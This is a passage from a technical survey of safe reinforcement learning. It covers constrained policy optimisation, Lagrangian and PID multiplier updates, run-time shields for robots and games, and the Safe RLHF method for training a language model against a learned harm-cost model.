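In control engineering, the rule for $\lambda$ is called integral control, because $\lambda$ is a running total of past excess cost. It peaks only when the cost has fallen back to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaked. Stooke and colleagues found this lag in the training curves of simulated robots. The usual convergence proofs don't help, because they assume that $\lambda$ changes more slowly than the policy, which leaves time for many updates above the limit. A larger $K_I$ shrinks the oscillations, but in noisy tasks it also makes $\lambda$ swing between extremes, which reduces the agent's reward.

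Their remedy adds two terms from the standard controller used in industry:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\, \partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the running total of the excess, and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The $K_P$ term acts as soon as the cost goes over the limit and eases off when it comes back down. In the two-state example, any positive $K_P$ damps the cycle, and $q$ settles at 0.25. The $K_D$ term can act before the cost reaches the limit.

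Stooke and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks. They compared a wide range of $K_I$ in four tasks, and in all four, adding the $K_P$ term reduced the total excess cost during training for every $K_I$ below 0.1. In a task with a four-legged robot, the $K_D$ term removed the overshoot. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the best $\lambda$ 10 times larger too, so $\lambda$ adjusts too slowly under the old settings. To correct for this, they rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, which made the learning curves nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. These methods make violations smaller and shorter, but they don't guarantee that a policy stays within the limit during training.

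Besides lag in $\lambda$, errors in the network that predicts future cost can cause violations, as Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. If the predicted cost is too low, the policy update favours actions that are more harmful than predicted. Their method stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost near them, which significantly reduced violations in their experiments.

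### Constrained Policy Optimization

A different approach is to check each update against the limit before making it. The difficulty is that nobody knows the cost of a new policy until the agent has run it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), estimate it from data that the agent collected under the current policy $\pi_k$. Each update solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

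The expectations use states from the current policy and actions from the new one, so the estimate is wrong to the extent that the new policy leads the agent to different states. The last condition limits this error by keeping the new policy in a "trust region" around the current one, where the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over states, is at most the step size $\delta$.

Achiam and colleagues prove that a policy that solves this problem satisfies

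$$V_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The quantity $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.01, the last term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$.

This bound is very loose. If each step costs between 0 and 1, no policy's discounted cost can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.07. With $\epsilon_C = 1$, guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 would require a step size of about $5 \times 10^{-9}$, two million times smaller. In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues set cost limits between 0.1 and 10 and used a discount factor of 0.995, which raises the term to about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_C$.

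Most of the looseness comes from the part of the proof that bounds how differently the two policies distribute their time across states. A step size of 0.01 lets the probabilities of actions shift by up to 7% on average. The proof allows these shifts to accumulate over the whole future, and bounds the summed difference in state shares by 14. But two sets of shares that each add up to 1 can't differ by more than 2 in total. Using 2 instead would give $200\,\epsilon_C$, one seventh of the theorem's bound. For much smaller steps, the theorem gives the tighter bound. If the discount factor is 0, as in the two-state example, the extra term vanishes because the agent's choices no longer affect which states count.

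### From the theorem to the algorithm

Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that keeps every policy within the limit, provided the initial policy is. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from the current policy and tightens the limit in the same way. With a discount factor near 1, these penalties are so large that the policy would hardly change, so CPO uses the trust region instead, which gives only the weaker bound.

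The program that runs is a further approximation. It treats the reward and cost as linear functions of the network's parameters $\theta$ and the KL divergence as quadratic:

$$\max_\theta \; g^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\hat{V}_c - d) + b^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_k)^\top H (\theta - \theta_k) \le \delta$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $H$ describes how quickly the policy's behaviour changes with its parameters. With a single cost limit, this problem has an exact solution, which includes a multiplier that CPO recomputes at each update. CPO then shortens the step, if necessary, until the sampled estimates satisfy the original conditions.

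Sometimes the current policy is so far over the limit that nothing in the trust region satisfies the linearised condition. CPO then ignores reward and takes a recovery step, which goes as far as the trust region allows in the direction that reduces cost fastest:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

The worst-case bound does not cover recovery steps or errors in estimating $g$, $b$ and the current cost from samples. To compensate, Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin. A small network predicts the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and CPO limits the true cost plus this prediction.

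Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, handle recovery differently, by taking a step that considers only reward and then moving to the nearest policy that meets the estimated limit. They prove a bound that also covers updates starting above the limit and grows with the size of the existing violation. On average across four tasks, their method had more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than the methods they compared it with.

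### CPO's early success and the Safety Gym results

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on three simulated robots: a point, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrow strip. In another it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. They compared CPO with primal-dual training that used equivalent trust-region updates, running each method 5 or 10 times per task.

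CPO held the cost close to the limit in every task. Primal-dual training usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. In one case, the ant stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, around iteration 350, when the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept the point robot safe but could greatly reduce its reward. Fixed penalties were worse still. With a weight of 1, the circling ant incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Most of these comparisons used the cost with the added safety margin, since the algorithms were limiting that quantity.

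Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, compared the methods and got the opposite result. They used 18 Safety Gym environments, which combined three robots, three tasks and two obstacle densities. The layout changed at the start of every episode, so an agent could not memorise a safe route. Each step with an unsafe contact added a cost of 1, and the limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged one for 100 million, with three runs per environment. The table gives averages relative to unconstrained PPO. TRPO is the unconstrained algorithm that CPO extends.

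| Method | Final reward | Final excess over the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned more reward than the Lagrangian methods mainly because it exceeded the cost limit. Ray and colleagues attribute this to its approximation errors and infer that these environments were harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the network that had provided CPO's safety margin, so the version they tested was not quite the original algorithm.

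The Lagrangian methods gave up a lot of reward to stay safe. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward, although unconstrained PPO could control the robot well. The small excess in the table also describes only the end of training. The last column counts all unsafe steps, but it is an average, so a long enough run could still score well even if most of its unsafe steps came early.

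### What "zero violation" means

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) removes the remaining excess by training against a stricter limit, $d - \kappa$. If the algorithm's error in the cost is smaller than $\kappa$, the policy it returns meets the real limit. The margin can shrink as the number of samples grows, and it reduces the best attainable reward by at most $\kappa/\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is how far below the limit some policy is known to keep the cost. Ignoring logarithms, the number of samples needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the best reward is proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, compared with $1/\epsilon^5$ for the best earlier method with zero violation. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes 4 times as many samples instead of 32.

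The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for safe exploration than the title suggests. The guarantee covers only the expected cost of the final policy, and earlier policies may exceed the limit. The algorithm also needs a task with finitely many states and actions, and a simulator that can start from any state and action. The experiment used a queue with room for five customers.

Some newer results do cover the whole learning process. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every policy its algorithm uses while exploring and planning meets the limits (here $\delta$ is a chance of failure, not a step size). At first the agent chooses between a safe policy and uniformly random actions, with odds that keep the expected cost within the limit even if the random actions incur the worst possible cost. If the worst possible cost is 10,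 the safe policy costs 1 and the limit is 2, the agent has to choose the safe policy at least eight times out of nine.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a log barrier, a term that falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. With cautious step sizes, the barrier keeps all policies used in training strictly within the limit with high probability. In an experiment with a language model, primal-dual training produced a more helpful model than the barrier method did, but exceeded the limit during training.

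### Limiting the chance of a high cost

All of these guarantees concern expected cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) instead requires that an episode's total cost $C$ exceed a limit $\ell$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 2%, only about two episodes in a batch of 100 exceed the limit, so estimating this probability by counting them can't reliably guide an update.

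Their algorithm, Canary, uses the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost, which every episode helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

$$P(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2} \quad \text{if } \mu < \ell$$

The right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$ when $\ell - \mu \ge \sigma\sqrt{1/\varepsilon - 1}$. For $\varepsilon = 2\%$ the square root is 7, so the mean has to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If $\ell = 100$ and $\sigma = 10$, the mean cost can be at most 30. If the cost were normally distributed, the mean could be as high as about 79.

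Canary applies this condition inside CPO's trust region. If the mean is above the limit, Canary first brings it below. Tangri and Calliess tested it with $\varepsilon = 2\%$ in three simulated tasks: a walking robot with a limited battery, a robot avoiding hazards (adapted from Ji, Zhang and colleagues' *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark suite), and a walk across an icy lake. The table shows the share of 30 runs that kept the average probability of exceeding the limit at or below 2% over the second half of training, followed by the average reward. In these tests, CPO limits the observed share of episodes that exceed the limit, and CVaR-CPO limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes.

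| Method | Battery | Hazards | Icy lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 0%, 1,321 | 0%, 69.0 | 0%, 1.00 |
| CPO | 0%, 203 | 0%, 12.1 | 7%, 0.96 |
| CVaR-CPO | 0%, 123 | 87%, 6.4 | 53%, 0.93 |
| Canary | 100%, 81 | 87%, 4.0 | 87%, 0.67 |

Canary was the most reliable method overall, but it earned less reward than the other trust-region methods. In the battery task, only 0.2% of its episodes exceeded the limit, a tenth of what the designers allowed. But no run in the battery or hazard tasks satisfied the Cantelli condition. The typical margins were 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations, respectively, instead of 7, and the runs were safe because the inequality is so conservative. Assuming a normal distribution would have been a serious mistake, because at 6.1 standard deviations it would put the chance of exceeding the limit about two million times too low.

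Tangri and Calliess also extend CPO's worst-case bound, and the extended bound still contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Their experiments did not discount costs ($\gamma = 1$), which makes that factor infinite, so the evidence for Canary's safety is empirical.

### Shared assumptions

All of these methods need some policy that meets the limit, and several have stricter requirements. Bai and colleagues require a policy that stays strictly below the limit, and a log barrier method has to start from a policy that is already safe. In a new task, finding such a policy may be the hardest part.

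They also need enough samples to estimate the cost. For the simpler Safety Gym robots, a batch of 30,000 steps contains 30 episodes. If a policy causes a serious accident in one episode out of a thousand, about 97% of batches contain no such accident and so give $\lambda$ nothing to respond to. Safety margins and confidence intervals help with ordinary noise, but a method that learns about harm only from experience cannot learn to avoid a kind of accident it has never observed.

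The environment must also stay the same, because an estimate from the last batch applies to the next one only if actions still have the same effects. Ray and colleagues suggest testing agents that move to a new task with the same safety rules, since training on the new task might make them forget how to follow those rules.

Finally, the agent has to observe the correct cost at every step. Safety Gym's simulator meets this condition because it registers every contact that counts as unsafe. If a real robot's sensor missed 30% of collisions at random, a policy with a measured cost of 25 would cause about 36 collisions. If the sensor always missed one type of collision, training would not discourage that type. Ray and colleagues discuss a related criticism, that constraints don't solve the problem of specifying what people want but only move it from the reward to the cost. They reply that developers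 can learn costs from human data just as they learn rewards, and that a rule such as not hitting people should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product. They offer this as a conjecture, and their experiments used only hand-written costs.

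## Shields that block unsafe actions at run time

A shield can prevent a kind of accident that has never happened before, unlike methods that learn about harm only from experience. Its designer must supply a safety rule and a model of how the environment may behave. Software then works out in advance which actions could lead to a violation, and the shield blocks those actions during and after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea to reinforcement learning from research on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to their surroundings.

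### The specification and the abstraction

The safety rule has to be a safety specification, a precise statement of what must never happen. Alshiekh and colleagues write theirs in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as $G$ ("always") and $X$ ("at the next step"). One of their examples is a controller that opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. The formulas $G(\text{level} > 0)$ and $G(\text{level} < 100)$ state that the tank never runs dry or overflows. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. For closing, this is

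$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

In words, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now.

A rule is a safety specification if every violation becomes definite after a finite time. "The tank must eventually hold 50 litres" doesn't qualify, because the tank could always reach 50 litres later. Standard algorithms translate a safety specification into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks events and enters an error state when they break the rule. The tank's automaton tracks how long ago the valve last switched.

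The model of the environment is called the abstraction. For the tank, it specifies an outflow of 0 to 1 litre per second and an inflow of 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open. It leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn. An abstraction can be crude and may allow things that can't really happen, but it must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything that can.

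### The safety game

The automaton and the abstraction together define a game. At each step, the environment makes a move that the abstraction allows, and then the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the automaton ever enters its error state. The winning region is the set of positions from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does.

To find the winning region, an algorithm starts with every position in which the rule is unbroken. It then removes each position where some move by the environment would leave the agent with no action leading to a remaining position, and repeats this until no such positions remain. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent in this region.

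A car driving towards a cliff shows why this is stricter than checking the next step. At each step the car lowers its speed by 1, holds it or raises it by 1, then moves forward by its new speed. It falls if its distance from the cliff reaches 0. A car that brakes at every step from speed $v$ travels $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = v(v-1)/2$ before it stops, so the winning region contains the states where the distance is greater than $v(v-1)/2$.

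Suppose the car is at distance 4 and moving at speed 3. It needs a distance greater than 3, so it is still in the winning region. It has three options:

| Action | New speed | New distance | Distance must exceed | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Hold speed | 3 | 1 | 3 | No |
| Accelerate | 4 | 0 | 6 | No |

Holding speed would not make the car fall on this step, so a filter that checked only the next position would permit it. But it would leave the car at distance 1 and speed 3, where even braking moves the car forward by 2, so it would fall on the next step. The elimination algorithm removes distances 1 and 2 at speed 3 in its first round. It removes distance 3 at speed 3 in the second round, because braking from there leads to distance 1 at speed 2, which it removed in the first. From distance 4, the shield makes the car brake at every step until it stops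 at distance 1.

The game for the tank has 602 positions. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds and could add 6 litres while nothing flows out.

### Where the shield acts and what it guarantees

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

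Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of both kinds of shield. The first is safety, meaning that an agent that starts in the winning region never breaks the rule. Some action always keeps the agent in that region, and the shield permits only such actions. This holds from the first step of training and for any learning algorithm, however badly it performs.

The second property is minimum interference. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, the action creates a chance of a violation that no later choice can remove. No safe shield built from the same abstraction could therefore permit more. The shield may still block harmless actions, because the abstraction may allow behaviour that never occurs in the real environment. For example, it blocks opening the valve at 94 litres even if the tank's outflow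 never actually falls below half a litre per second, which would make opening the valve safe.

### Learning with a shield

The shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process, so any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with a shield, to the best policy that the shield permits. This holds only if the agent observes the shield's internal state, such as the time since the valve last switched, or the environment's state already determines it. A post-posed shield must also choose its replacements by a rule that may be random but does not change over time. Otherwise, the effect of a given proposal would change too.

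When the shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide whether to punish the agent for the action it proposed or give it the reward that the replacement earned. In an experiment on a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishments found the best path. But an agent that earns rewards for unsafe proposals has no reason to stop making them, and punishments don't guarantee that it will stop either.

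The shield therefore has to stay on after training. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, using a two-player version of the computer game Snake. In most of their experiments, agents trained with a shield learned less safe policies than agents trained without one, even when the shielded agents received penalties for blocked actions.

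Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on a simulated car driving around a block. The unshielded agent still crashed at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. Computing the shield took two seconds. In the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*, a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without affecting the agent's performance. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, so it did not depend on sensors that might fail.

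### When the brakes fail

Suppose the car is at distance 4 and speed 3. It brakes, as the shield requires, but the brakes fail once, so the speed stays at 3 and the car moves to distance 1. The brakes work on the next step, but the car still moves forward by 2 and goes over the cliff.

The safety proof is still valid, because it covers only environments that fit the abstraction, in which braking always works. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore count any event that the abstraction rules out as a win for the agent in their game. After such an event the agent can no longer lose, so the shield permits every action, including accelerating towards the cliff.

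The designer can include brake failures in the abstraction. If the brakes may fail once, the car needs room for one more step at its current speed, so its distance must be greater than $v(v+1)/2$, which is 6 at speed 3. If the brakes may fail any number of times, the shield can rule out every possible accident only by never letting the car move. This makes the car useless, even if a long run of failures is extremely unlikely.

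### Limiting the risk of each action

A probabilistic shield limits the probability of a violation instead of requiring that violations be impossible, so the abstraction has to include the probability of each transition. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is below a threshold, or the least risky actions if there are none below it.

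In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. It had a 10% chance of slipping, either towards the lava or away from it depending on the tile. Shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

A threshold of this kind limits the risk of each action, but not of the whole episode. The calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action, but at the next step the shield lets it take another risk. If an agent takes a 1% risk of an accident at each of 100 steps, the probability of at least one accident is

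$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

To keep the total at 1%, the agent could take a risk of only about 0.01% at each step.

Könighofer and colleagues use a shield that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and compares each action with the safest one available. It does its calculations while the agent is running and covers only situations the agent may soon reach, so it can handle environments too large to analyse in advance. They acknowledge that the agent may still reach a situation where every action is dangerous. The shield then permits dangerous actions because its threshold is relative to the safest available action.

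### Why a limit on total risk forces a choice

A designer might want a shield that keeps total risk within a limit and never interferes with a policy that already meets that limit. Classical shields do both when the limit is zero. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state task in which no shield can do both.

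One example amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent to one of two rooms. Each room has a safe exit and a bad exit that always leads to disaster, and the limit on total risk is 50%. A policy that takes the bad exit in only one of the rooms has a risk of exactly 50%, so the shield must not interfere with it. But a policy that takes the bad exit in both rooms always ends in disaster. When the agent heads for the bad exit in room 1, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in room 2. If the shield permits the bad exit in both rooms, it lets the disastrous policy through, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

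A nonzero limit on total risk is difficult for a shield to enforce because the total depends on what the agent would do in every possible course of events, and the shield observes only one of them. A limit of zero avoids this problem because the total is zero only if the risk is zero in every case.

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. A pessimistic shield is built on the assumption that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else. This guarantees that the limit holds, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a classical shield. An optimistic shield is built on the assumption of the safest possible behaviour elsewhere, so it permits every safe policy and some unsafe ones. A saturated shield guarantees that the limit holds, and permitting any further policy would break that guarantee. In the example, one such shield permits the bad exit in room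 1 and always blocks it in room 2.

There are usually many saturated shields, and Heck and colleagues' online shield moves toward one of them step by step. It starts as a classical shield and records the choices it blocks. After each episode, it permits a blocked choice if even the riskiest policy this would allow still meets the limit. It can't do this during an episode, because it would then permit the bad exit in whichever room the agent entered.

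The table shows results for a greedy agent, which ignores safety, in two of the tasks. In one, a device serves requests on a limited battery, and in the other, a robot crosses a slippery corridor with a pit. The first figure is the total risk and the second is the share of the agent's actions that the shield permitted. The offline shield uses the same method as the online one but works from recorded behaviour.

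| Shield | Battery, limit 5% | Corridor, limit 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9%, all | 12.5%, all |
| Classical | 0%, 77% | 0%, 2% |
| Threshold for each action | 47.9%, nearly all | 0%, 2% |
| Online | 4.7%, 84% | 10.0%, 20% |
| Offline | 5.0%, 85% | 10.0%, 20% |

The threshold for each action had almost no effect in one task and was as strict as a classical shield in the other. The online and offline shields met both limits and permitted more than the classical one, but they need the exact transition probabilities.

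### Robust shields: learning the probabilities

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that the designer knows the transition probabilities. They estimate a range for each probability from samples and build a shield that is safe for every combination of values within those ranges.

Their shield keeps track of a violation budget $y$, the probability of a violation that the agent may still run. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a budget $y(s')$ to each state $s'$ that might come next. The shield permits this choice if

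$$\max_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, y(s') \le y$$

where $P$ is any distribution over next states that fits the ranges. The agent can't assign a state a budget smaller than the risk that the shield calculates to be unavoidable from there.

This solves the two-room problem because the agent has to divide its budget before the coin toss. With a budget of 50%, it can assign 100% to room 1 and 0% to room 2, or the other way round, but it can't assign 100% to both. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield permits is safe for all values in the ranges. They also prove that, under some further conditions, for every safe policy there is a permitted one that earns at least as much reward, apart from a small approximation error.

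The ranges have to contain all the true probabilities at once, so a task with many transitions needs more data. Suppose a task has 1,000 possible transitions and the overall confidence level is 95%. If an action never causes a particular accident in 100 tries, the formula for the ranges still allows that accident a probability of up to 10%. After 20,000 tries without an accident, the upper end falls to about 0.05%. With too few samples, the ranges may be so wide that no policy meets the limit in the worst case, so no shield can be built. This happened in one version of a Pacman task.

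Sampling alone can't show that an accident is impossible, so the designer has to know which transitions can occur or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. Under that assumption, enough samples without an accident can rule one out. The guarantee doesn't cover accidents rarer than the assumed minimum.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on three tasks, each in two versions, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built, and their rewards approached those of a shield with exact probabilities as the number of samples grew. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards but frequently failed to meet the safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. All the samples came from a simulator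 that allowed any action in any state, including dangerous ones. Collecting them on real equipment could cause the accidents the shield is meant to prevent.

### Recovery policies and learned safety critics

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) also does not need a model supplied in advance. Its agent learns a task policy for earning reward and a backup policy for minimising the probability of a violation. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If the estimate is below the current step's allowance $\epsilon_t$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

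The estimate can come from known transition probabilities, from a model that the agent learns, or from a safety critic, which is a network or table trained to predict violations directly. All three methods assume that an action's danger shows up within a fixed number of steps.

To limit the total risk to $\epsilon$, the designer chooses allowances that add up to at most $\epsilon$, such as 0.01% for each of 100 steps if the limit is 1%. Goodall and Belardinelli state that the total risk then stays within the limit if the backup policy would meet the limit on its own. But their proof omits some of the risk taken while the backup policy is in control. Suppose the limit is 10%, split evenly between two steps. On the first step, every action has a 9% risk, above the 5% allowance, so the backup policy takes over but still runs the 9% risk. On the second step, a risk-free action is available, but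 the task policy proposes one with a 4% risk and the shield permits it. The total risk is about 12.6%. The limit holds if the designer first subtracts the backup policy's starting risk, here 9%, and divides only the remainder among the steps.

When the agent has to learn the probabilities, the guarantee also depends on how much data it has. For the learned model, the agent must try each action in each state a number of times that grows with $(H/\epsilon')^2\,|S|$, where $H$ is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, $\epsilon'$ is the allowed error and $|S|$ is the number of states. With 30 steps, an error of 0.01 and 100 states, this is 900 million tries, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For the safety critic, the theorem guarantees only that its estimates eventually become correct if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Until then, the critic may let unsafe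 actions through, so this version can't prevent the first accident of a new kind either.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the version with known probabilities to ProbShield, an earlier shield they developed with Edwin Hamel-De le Court. In ProbShield, the agent also divides a risk budget among the possible next states. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation, followed by the reward.

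| Task | Required safety | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951, −21.4 | 0.990, −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000, 1.00 | 0.978, 0.93 |
| Grid with coloured bombs | 0.99 | 0.997, 26.3 | 0.985, 19.0 |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.993, 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward in every task. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the agent having simpler choices, since it doesn't have to learn how to divide a budget. Each method missed the safety requirement once, by no more than that result's reported margin of error.

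RECREG was also tested on *Seaquest* with a neural network that learned to predict the game from its images. One of the rules was that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and had a low rate of violations. The allowance was 1% at every step, and an episode could last 27,000 steps, so the allowances could add up to 270. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the theorem gives no limit on the total risk here. The low rate of violations is an experimental result, and it depended on the game correctly reporting every violation during training. Human labellers can't do this for the learned filters that developers place around language models.

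## Training a language model against a learned cost model

Dai and colleagues trained a network on human labels to estimate whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, since no simulator can measure this. Their method, Safe RLHF, adjusts a multiplier $\lambda$ during training to keep the average estimate under a limit. They describe it as the first method to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF, and later researchers have often reused their data and models.

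### Separate labels and a cost model with a zero

The project used a test to select 70 labellers from about 200 candidates. A labeller first marked each question-and-answer pair as safe or harmful. A pair was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. The labeller then ranked answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

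Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings. The cost model also needed a zero point, which rankings alone can't supply. If $y_w$ is the more harmful response in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, training the cost model $C$ minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big)$$

where $s$ is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term gives the more harmful response a higher cost. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, as if the labeller had compared each response with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary. A cost therefore corresponds to a probability. The model predicts an even chance of a "safe" label at a cost of 0, and a 95% chance at a cost of −3.

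The rankings still matter after the labels have set the cost model's zero point. When the researchers replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier, training reduced harm much less.

On test data, the cost models from the three rounds of training ranked 74% to 76% of pairs correctly, and a later model trained on data from all rounds ranked 70% correctly. Labellers themselves agreed about harmlessness only 66.53% of the time. If they make independent errors at the same rate on every pair, this agreement rate implies that each labeller is right about 79% of the time, so even a perfect cost model would match only about 79% of their rankings. The models were more accurate at separating safe from harmful responses, at 96% in the first round and about 85% in the next two. The drop may reflect harder data, since the later rounds included prompts that the previous model had failed on.

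### How λ changes during training

As the language model writes responses, the reward and cost models score them, and the algorithm keeps a moving average $\bar{C}$ of the cost. It then updates the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, (\bar{C} - d)$$

Updating the logarithm of $\lambda$ keeps $\lambda$ positive but makes a small $\lambda$ slow to recover. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and an average cost 5 above the limit, one update raises $\lambda$ by 22% if it starts at 1, but by only 2% if it starts at 0.1.

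The policy update is PPO-Lagrangian, with the same division by $1 + \lambda$ that Stooke and colleagues used for robots. Dai and colleagues put half of the KL penalty into the reward and half into the cost, so after the division the policy in effect maximises

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r - \lambda c]}{1 + \lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A larger $\lambda$ shifts the emphasis from reward to cost without changing the strength of the KL penalty. The cost limit $d$ was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third.

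### From 53% harmful responses to 2.45%

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses. It often gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt, which made it useful for collecting comparisons. In each of three rounds, the researchers gathered new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the language model against them. The language model from one round became the reference model for the next.

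Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added prompts that exposed weaknesses. After the first round, for example, the model refused to name an ideal murder weapon but then discussed which weapons might suit a murderer.

Human labellers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model. In direct comparisons by human judges, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. These gaps correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%.

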